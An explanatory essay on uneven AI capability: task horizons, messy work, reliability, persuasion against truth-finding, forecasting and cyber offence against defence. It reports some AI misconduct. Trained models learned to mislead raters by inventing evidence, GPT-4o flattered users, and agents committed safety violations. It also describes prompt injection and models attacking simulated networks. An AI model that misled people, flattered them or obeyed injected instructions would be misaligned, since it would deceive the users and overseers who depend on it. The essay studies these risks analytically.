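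Neither reply answers Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If contractors always take ten times as long as insiders, both horizons should still double at the same rate. But four months is only long enough for about one doubling, so slow growth over that period is weak evidence of a slower trend. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

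Even if the replies are right, figures like OpenAI's are more useful to a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over to an agent. The company would otherwise usually give that work to an employee who already knows the project, not to a contractor who has never seen it.

### Length, feedback and context

The contractors took longer because they lacked context, such as memories of earlier bugs and a sense of what the organisation cared about. Long tasks usually need more such context than short ones and tend to give less feedback along the way. It is therefore unclear whether long tasks are hard for AI because of their length or mostly because of missing context and poor feedback.

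Feedback can greatly raise an agent's success rate if its failures are random. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 27-hour horizon, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour job in one go. If someone divides the job into nine three-hour stages, checks each one and lets the agent repeat any failed stage once, its chance of passing each stage is 93% on the first attempt and 99.5% with the second attempt included. Its chance of completing the same 27-hour job rises to 95%.

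Lean checks every step in this way, which may be why length didn't prevent the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A person writing 100 lines of Lean a day would need about 700 years to write 17 million lines. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since a person would have looked for a shorter proof and many people could have shared the writing.

But a second attempt doesn't help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. It probably lacked some skill or piece of knowledge for those tasks, and a longer task has more places where such a gap can matter. Accumulated mistakes better explain the tasks with mixed results. If this division holds for newer models, length itself causes failure on only a minority of tasks and is associated with some other cause on the rest.

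The answer affects how far one can extend METR's trend beyond software. Software gives an agent constant feedback, because it can run its code and see what breaks. A planner deciding where a city should build houses for the next 20 years gets almost none. If agents complete long software tasks because they can test their work as they go, a one-month horizon in software would not imply a similar horizon in city planning.

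Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, such as only the first part of a longer job, and running each version repeatedly. Researchers could also keep the length fixed and add a check after every stage, or give the agent the notes that an experienced employee would have. If success then rose sharply, the obstacle would have been a lack of feedback or context, and developers could work on those directly without waiting for horizons to double.

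## Tidy and messy working conditions

An experienced employee's notes can help an AI agent only with what the employee can write down. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner asks how much of a job's context someone could paste into a model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. A code base is close to ideal, because it is already text. Toner contrasts it with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. She uses several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date. She also has to know who can approve an exception, whether to email or call them, and how to stay on good enough terms that they will help.

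*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes organisational difficulty from technical difficulty, which is what remains once a worker has the goal, the information and the authority to act. In one example, a human resources employee has to determine staff service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, some of whom may disagree. Only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks (23%) are presented as including any organisational difficulty.

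Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured what happens when agents have to find their own context. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's files, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events there. In half the runs, the agent got only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. In the other half, it got every file the employee in that job could see, which was 775 files for some jobs.

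| | Files an expert picked | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Agent's work met the marking criterion | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Work met the criterion when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both conditions, so better searching might close the gap. But the sample is small, and the true drop in the second row could be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points. The experiment also covers only context that someone had written down. Better searching would not help an agent at Georgetown find out whom to call about an exception, because that knowledge is unwritten.

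Kwa and colleagues describe a more extreme case from METR's own work, in which the job was to add simple comments to ten files of code. It took people who knew the code less than five minutes and an outside contractor an hour and a half. Three models from 2024 failed at it in about 30 attempts.

### The messiness score

Real work is messier than a test in other ways besides missing context. Kwa and colleagues asked 16 yes-or-no questions about each of METR's longer tasks and counted the yes answers to get its messiness score. The questions include whether the surroundings change while the agent does nothing, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, and whether an opponent will exploit weak play. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

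Kwa and colleagues then predicted each task's success rate from its length and compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points. If a model completes 60% of tasks of a given length, it should complete about 44% of equally long tasks that are two points messier.

However, AI performance improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks. This suggests that messiness delays AI progress rather than stopping it, at least for the fairly tidy tasks that METR used. Nobody knows whether the same is true of work as messy as writing a research paper. The score may also exaggerate the effect of messiness, because METR chose factors that it expected to be difficult for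 the models of the time.

Things that make a task messy for people don't always make it harder for AI. In one experiment, METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People's completion time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question had called the "ARA report" the "AR report". The model often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. The vaguer question left out the phrase, and the model searched more widely.

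### Settings with an adversary

An opponent adds only one point to METR's score but can matter much more, because opponents look for cases in which a system fails. Toner contrasted scientists who use AI in their own research, where everyone wants it to work, with services open to the public and with military uses. In prompt injection, for example, attackers hide instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's. Toner said models were becoming harder to fool, but that people who put in time and effort could still fool them.

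Suppose a shop's AI agent wrongly pays a refund in response to one message in 10,000. If it gets 1,000 ordinary messages a day, it will pay one bad refund every ten days. But an attacker who discovers a message that works can send it 1,000 times a day. If the developer halves the number of messages that fool the agent, ordinary customers will get half as many bad refunds, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining messages can do as much damage as before.

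Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, argue that this kind of unevenness may outlast others. They expect better models to make fewer mistakes, but they expect the risk from attackers to stay the same or grow. They had six models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations on a scale of 0 to 5, both for how much time or money AI could save and for how much risk it would add. The occupations' average ratings ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 for savings and from 1.50 to 4.16 for risk. At least four of the six models named malicious misuse as a danger in 12% of low-risk tasks and in all 74 high-risk tasks.

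This is weak evidence that the risk will last. The ratings come from a single date, and human experts checked only some of them. The same models also named the dangers and set the level of risk, so one would expect the two to be related.

### Reliability and average success

A high average success rate may not be enough even when nobody is trying to make a system fail. An agent that makes unpredictable mistakes on one task in ten can be useful if someone checks its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliability separately from accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

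One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task in 60% of its attempts, so its consistency is 0.04. A company can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but it has to check everything the second one does.

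Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures.

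The consistency formula may explain some of the slow progress. A model that always fails a task gets a consistency score of 1. If its successor succeeds half the time, the score falls to 0, and it returns to 1 only when a later model always succeeds. Consistency can therefore stay flat while models improve. The study also used only two benchmarks, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

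According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide the terrible damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They also found that GPT-5.5 committed safety violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%, a less prominent result that arachnemag highlights in *AI's Reliability Gap*. A model judged what counted as a violation, so these figures are uncertain too.

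Rare failures are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. METR does not report time horizons at a 99% success rate, partly because doing so would require many more tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. The US aviation regulator's target, by comparison, is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

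### When the commonest task is the weakest

An average can also mislead because organisations do different work. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models organisations that choose an AI system by its benchmark score. The system does worse in use than on the benchmark when an organisation uses it most for the tasks it handles worst.

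Suppose two systems answer messages for online shops. System X has an error rate of 2% on delivery questions and 20% on refund requests, while System Y's rates are 16% and 8%.

| | Delivery questions | Refund requests | System X's error rate | System Y's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 50% | 50% | 11% | 12% |
| Bookshop | 90% | 10% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Clothes shop | 10% | 90% | 18.2% | 8.8% |

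System X does better on the benchmark and is the right choice for the bookshop, but a clothes shop will get about twice as many errors with it as with System Y. A system's error rate in a shop exceeds its error rate on the benchmark by Σ(*f* − *b*)*e*, where *e* is the system's error rate on a task, and *f* and *b* are that task's shares of the shop's messages and of the benchmark. For the clothes shop and System X, the difference is 0.4 × 20% − 0.4 × 2%, or 7.2 percentage points.

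The benchmark also mismeasures the value of improvements. Halving System X's errors on refunds would lower the clothes shop's error rate by 9 points, but the benchmark would show a gain of only 5 points. Gans recommends that providers publish results for each type of task, so that buyers can weight them by their own needs.

This helps only if buyers can tell which type of task they have. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers users who can't see where a system is weak. He compares them to people crossing a bridge with safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but walkers spend 80% of their time on the long ones, so they experience an average of 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the experienced average to 3.4 metres, but walkers still spend 80% of their time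 on the longer spans. Gans concludes that larger models can get better on average while remaining just as uneven. The unevenness may matter less, though. Someone who accepts an experienced average of up to 6 metres would refuse to cross the first bridge but could cross the second.

### Waymo and the construction closure

Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, Waymo's taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026. California nevertheless banned them from its freeways on 11 November.

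Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen Waymo cars enter construction zones repeatedly, despite corrective measures. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to stop freeway rides in California.

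A low overall crash rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose construction closures account for one mile in 10,000, and Waymo's cars have 100 times as many injury crashes there as human drivers do. For every 100 injury crashes human drivers would have on all roads, Waymo's cars would then have about 19 instead of 18. That is still 81% fewer, even though the cars would be extremely dangerous to road crews.

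A fleet can also repeat the same mistake many times. If one person drives past the cones at a road closure, the next driver will probably stop, but cars that run the same software may all misread the closure.

The ban leads to more crashes if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Waymo's overall figure isn't enough to determine how many more, because it doesn't show how the cars compare with people on freeways. Even 270 million miles is too little to tell us much about deaths. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three deaths if people had driven the same distance. A regulator who wants to prevent deaths therefore has to pay attention to near misses, such as cars entering a closure without hitting anyone.

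## Persuading people and finding the truth

All the axes so far have been task axes, but the one between persuasion and truth is a use axis. In a conversation about a new tax, for example, an AI might try to win a person over or help them work out whether the tax is a good idea. Christiano gives persuading someone as an example of an easy goal and helping them figure out what is true as an example of a hard one. He credits the contrast to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety.

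Persuasion is easier to train than truth-finding because developers can measure agreement immediately. A chatbot can ask at the end of a conversation whether the person now supports a proposed tax, and a company that runs a million conversations a day can collect a score from each one. It may take ten years to learn whether the tax does any good, and we may never know, since nobody can see what would have happened without it.

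### Training on approval

When developers train a model on human ratings, the raters can only reward what looks right to them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes how people comparing two answers often prefer one that is confident but slightly wrong to one that is accurate but hedged, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to favour confidence.

A hypothetical group of raters approves 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers with weak arguments and 65% of wrong answers with strong arguments. A model that is right half the time and argues weakly for its wrong answers will have 65% of its answers approved. If it learns to argue well for the wrong ones, its approval rises to 77.5% with no gain in accuracy. To get the same approval without better arguments, it would have to be right 75% of the time. Training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn, arguing well for wrong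 answers or being right more often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in real people. In one experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training the model on a reward model of human preferences raised the share of its answers that people accepted by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often it was correct. People accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers after training, up from 46.7%. The trained model had learned to invent evidence or quote the story selectively.

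These results are less convincing than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they fixed these problems in one setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

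Both results fit the example of the raters. When a model could read the whole story, being right was an easier way to win approval, while a model that saw only a fragment could do little except sound plausible. Many political questions are like the second case, because neither the model nor the rater has enough information to know the answer.

An update to OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o model similarly made it flatter users, and the company withdrew the update in April 2025. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) also found that training for warmth made models more sycophantic, or readier to tell people what they want to hear.

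### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

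They then tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. In the most successful kind of extra training, they taught a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The language model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw the one predicted to persuade them most. This raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Across the study, extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

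Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in pretraining would add about 1.6 points.

A model that relies on facts could leave people better informed, but more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and accuracy. An AI fact-checker rated the accuracy of the claims.

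| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choose Llama models' replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Train Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Tell a Llama model to make up information | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

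The last row suggests that false claims are a side effect of persuasion rather than its cause. It is a weak test, though, because the instruction only slightly changed how many false claims the model made. The number of claims predicted persuasion better, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Perhaps a model trying to make as many claims as possible runs out of true ones.

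Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most persuasive methods would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all the settings they tested was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive model would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, while someone in an average conversation would hear about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one. It isn't obvious which of them would end up better informed.

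These participants were mostly judging policies. In the experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants considered whom to support for US president. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

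### AI against elite debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with human persuaders, including 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

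The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to replies as short and slow as a debater's. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

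An ability to produce facts quickly can be worrying even without a skill for deception, because the listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

AI was also better at raising money. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

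When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change most people's politics for long. Regular conversations could have a larger effect, but few people may want to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy outside a paid experiment.

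### Forecasting

The ability to find the truth is harder to test because researchers need to know the right answer to score a response. They can instead ask for predictions and score them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

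*Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early results from ForecastBench, a forecasting test covering politics, finance and other subjects, in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best models of the time scored 0.136, or 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that work in 2025 narrowed the gap between AI and superforecasters but did not close it.

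Forecasting has improved steadily enough for ForecastBench's researchers to project when models will match superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports their estimate as around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. AI was beating elite debaters by around the end of 2025, so if the projection is right, forecasting is about a year behind persuasion, and at most about two.

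A test on the 2026 football World Cup used a more demanding standard, the betting market. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models search the web before each of the 104 matches and give probabilities for the result. None had a better Brier score than the market. All four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so combining their forecasts would probably not have helped much. But few people can beat the market either, and developers have since released stronger models.

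Forecasting is also one of the easiest parts of truth-seeking to train, because events such as elections and football matches produce definite results within months, and a developer can reward a model for predicting them well. A model that learns to do this might still give poor answers about the effects of a tax, which may stay in dispute indefinitely.

### Fact-checking and voting information

AI is fairly good at checking individual claims. In the *Science* experiments, the AI fact-checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A company could therefore use one model to catch many of the false claims that another makes, but it has little reason to do so if it cares only about persuading people.

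Ordinary chatbots still repeat many falsehoods. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In August 2025, the ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of NewsGuard's prompts about the news, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate rose partly because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which they did 31% of the time in 2024. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%.

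Questions about how to vote are a simpler test, because the answers are usually on an official website. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR, describes a study of seven chatbots before the November US midterm elections, in which about 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or out of date. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

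Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface, but the researchers said Claude's answers on the web were comparable. The differences between chatbots suggest that many of these errors are avoidable. A chatbot that looks up the current deadline should do better than one that relies on its training data, however good the underlying model is.

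Other studies have found higher error rates. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate in early 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers in a May study had at least one factual error. The studies used different questions and methods, so they don't establish whether chatbots are improving.

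Chatbots can inform people despite these errors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that, around the UK's 2024 election, people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned about as much as people who searched the web.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. A version of GPT-4 then argued against the theory, responding to each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. Later experiments repeated the result, including one where participants believed they were talking to a person.

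The original experiment tested only whether AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. In a follow-up, Costello and others also had GPT-4o argue for theories that participants were unsure about, and it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. But it became much less effective at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. This suggests that the truth is easier to argue for if the speaker can't invent evidence.

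An opponent who exposes false claims may have a similar effect. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

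This result may not extend far beyond reading comprehension, because a debater can often settle a question about a story by quoting the right passage. A debate about a new tax would offer fewer decisive quotations. Another 2024 study, by researchers at Google DeepMind, found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but had mixed results on other kinds of question. In the persuasion experiments, people heard from only one side, so the results don't show how persuasive false claims would be if an equally capable opponent replied.

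### Evidence of a growing gap

AI is clearly better than people at persuasion, and how it compares with them at forecasting is less certain, but this doesn't show that the gap between the two abilities is growing. The *Science* experiments compare many models and settings, but only over a short period. Some newer models, such as GPT-4.5, made more false claims than older ones, such as GPT-3.5, but among models with the same extra training, larger ones were more accurate.

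A better test would have successive models argue for both true and false answers to the same questions, with new listeners each time. If one model moved people 10 points towards true answers and 6 points towards false ones, true answers would have a 4-point advantage. If its successor moved them 15 and 14 points, that advantage would shrink to 1 point, even though AI had become better at defending the truth. If the successor moved them 15 and 8 points instead, more persuasive AI would be making them better informed. A consistent decline in the advantage over several generations would be strong evidence that persuasion was outpacing people's ability to tell true from false.

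The questions would need answers that neither the models nor the listeners could look up. Researchers could ask about the results of finished but unpublished medical or economic experiments, and reveal the answers afterwards. Dai is also concerned about philosophical questions, which have no such answers to reveal.

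## Attack and defence

People can use AI to check doubtful claims, and companies can use it to defend themselves against attacks. But a model that finds weaknesses in a company's network can help criminals break in as well as help staff repair the weaknesses. The axis between attack and defence concerns which side gains more as AI improves.

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance favours the defender by three to one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the term, such as how much damage attacks do. It also suggests that asking which side the balance favours may not be very useful, since people should try to help defenders either way. The direction in which the balance changes still matters for the long-term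 future, because it determines whether better AI will make people safer by default or only if someone steers it.

### Why attackers may gain first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts equally. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half of its border. The wall is nearly useless, because an invader will go around it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think something like this could have happened in 1940, when Germany took advantage of the gap in the Maginot Line that France had left partly to save money.

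They found a similar pattern for zero days, which are software flaws that developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each side finds a random selection of them. If the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the attacker will on average have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* that the defender missed. With 100 flaws, that is 9 when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 again when each finds 90.

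When an attacker and a defender each find a few flaws at random, they rarely find the same ones, so at first the attacker can still use almost all the flaws it finds. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker can find few that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every weak point, which isn't always possible. Suppose 100 missiles approach a ship, which fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. About 25 missiles get through. If both sides double their numbers, about 50 get through. The ship can't just fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect larger numbers of missiles to keep favouring the attacker.

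### When defenders are slow to repair

A flaw that defenders have found can still be exploited until they repair it. Suppose each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*, and defenders repair a share *q* of the flaws they find. The share of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not repaired is *p*(1 − *pq*).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (*p*) | Open to attack if defenders repair all they find (*q* = 1) | Open to attack if they repair half (*q* = 0.5) |
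|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 49.5% |

If defenders repair a share *q* of what they find, better AI helps attackers until *p* reaches 1/(2*q*) and helps defenders after that. If *q* is one half or less, *p* can never pass that point, so every improvement in AI helps attackers.

The same AI can therefore favour defence at one organisation and attack at another. If a bank repairs 95% of the flaws it finds and a dental surgery repairs 30%, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the share of the bank's flaws open to attack from 26% to 13% but increases the surgery's from 43% to 66%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, notes that defenders' late advantage assumes companies invest in defence.

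The formula leaves out several things. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Developers also add flaws when they write new code, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders win decisively only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Finally, a single open flaw may be enough for a break-in. If a program has 20 flaws and each independently has a 9% chance of being open, there is an 85% chance that at least one is open.

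Organisations use several layers of defence, so that an intruder who gets past one still has to get past the next before anyone notices. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) shows that the risk of a breach depends heavily on how fast the attacker is relative to the defender. In a simple model where the two sides race at each layer, an attacker as fast as the defender has an even chance at each one and gets through ten layers about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI makes the attacker twice as fast as the defender, the chance at each layer rises to two in three, and the attacker gets through all ten about once in 58 attempts. The defender would need about 17 layers to return to the original risk.

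However, defenders can slow the race down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how quickly anyone can transfer data. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so AI may speed them up less than expected.

### Tests of attacking ability

AI became much better at attacking networks in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI had simulated, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. This network had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a way in.

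GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

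The test differed from a real attack in three ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A criminal using the public version would have to get around the safeguards, and a company with a good security team might well notice an intruder within five hours. The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability since April, but much weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against a company watching for them.

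*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar jump over GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Even the best models in September therefore still failed on some targets.

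None of these tests measured defence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests of AI's cyber abilities, only one of which is explicitly about defending a system. Rapidly rising scores on such tests show that attackers have better tools, but not whether defenders' tools have improved as much.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch also distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means using the flaw to do something the software's owner did not authorise. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

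The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But the organisations were also spending far more on searching for flaws, so older models might have found many of them with the same budget.

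Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, is a better comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs, so there may have been little left to find.

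Defenders are worse off when AI gets much better at exploiting flaws without a matching improvement in finding them. Both sides benefit from finding flaws, but attackers have more use for exploiting them. If attackers went from being able to exploit one in five of the flaws open to them to four in five, the danger would be four times as great even if nobody got better at finding flaws. Defenders also benefit from this skill, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks this is why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, which saves defenders a lot of time.

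### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April, it limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to secure important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a differential access programme. It is a clear case of differential progress by design, because Anthropic tried to control who could use the model first without making it worse at attacking.

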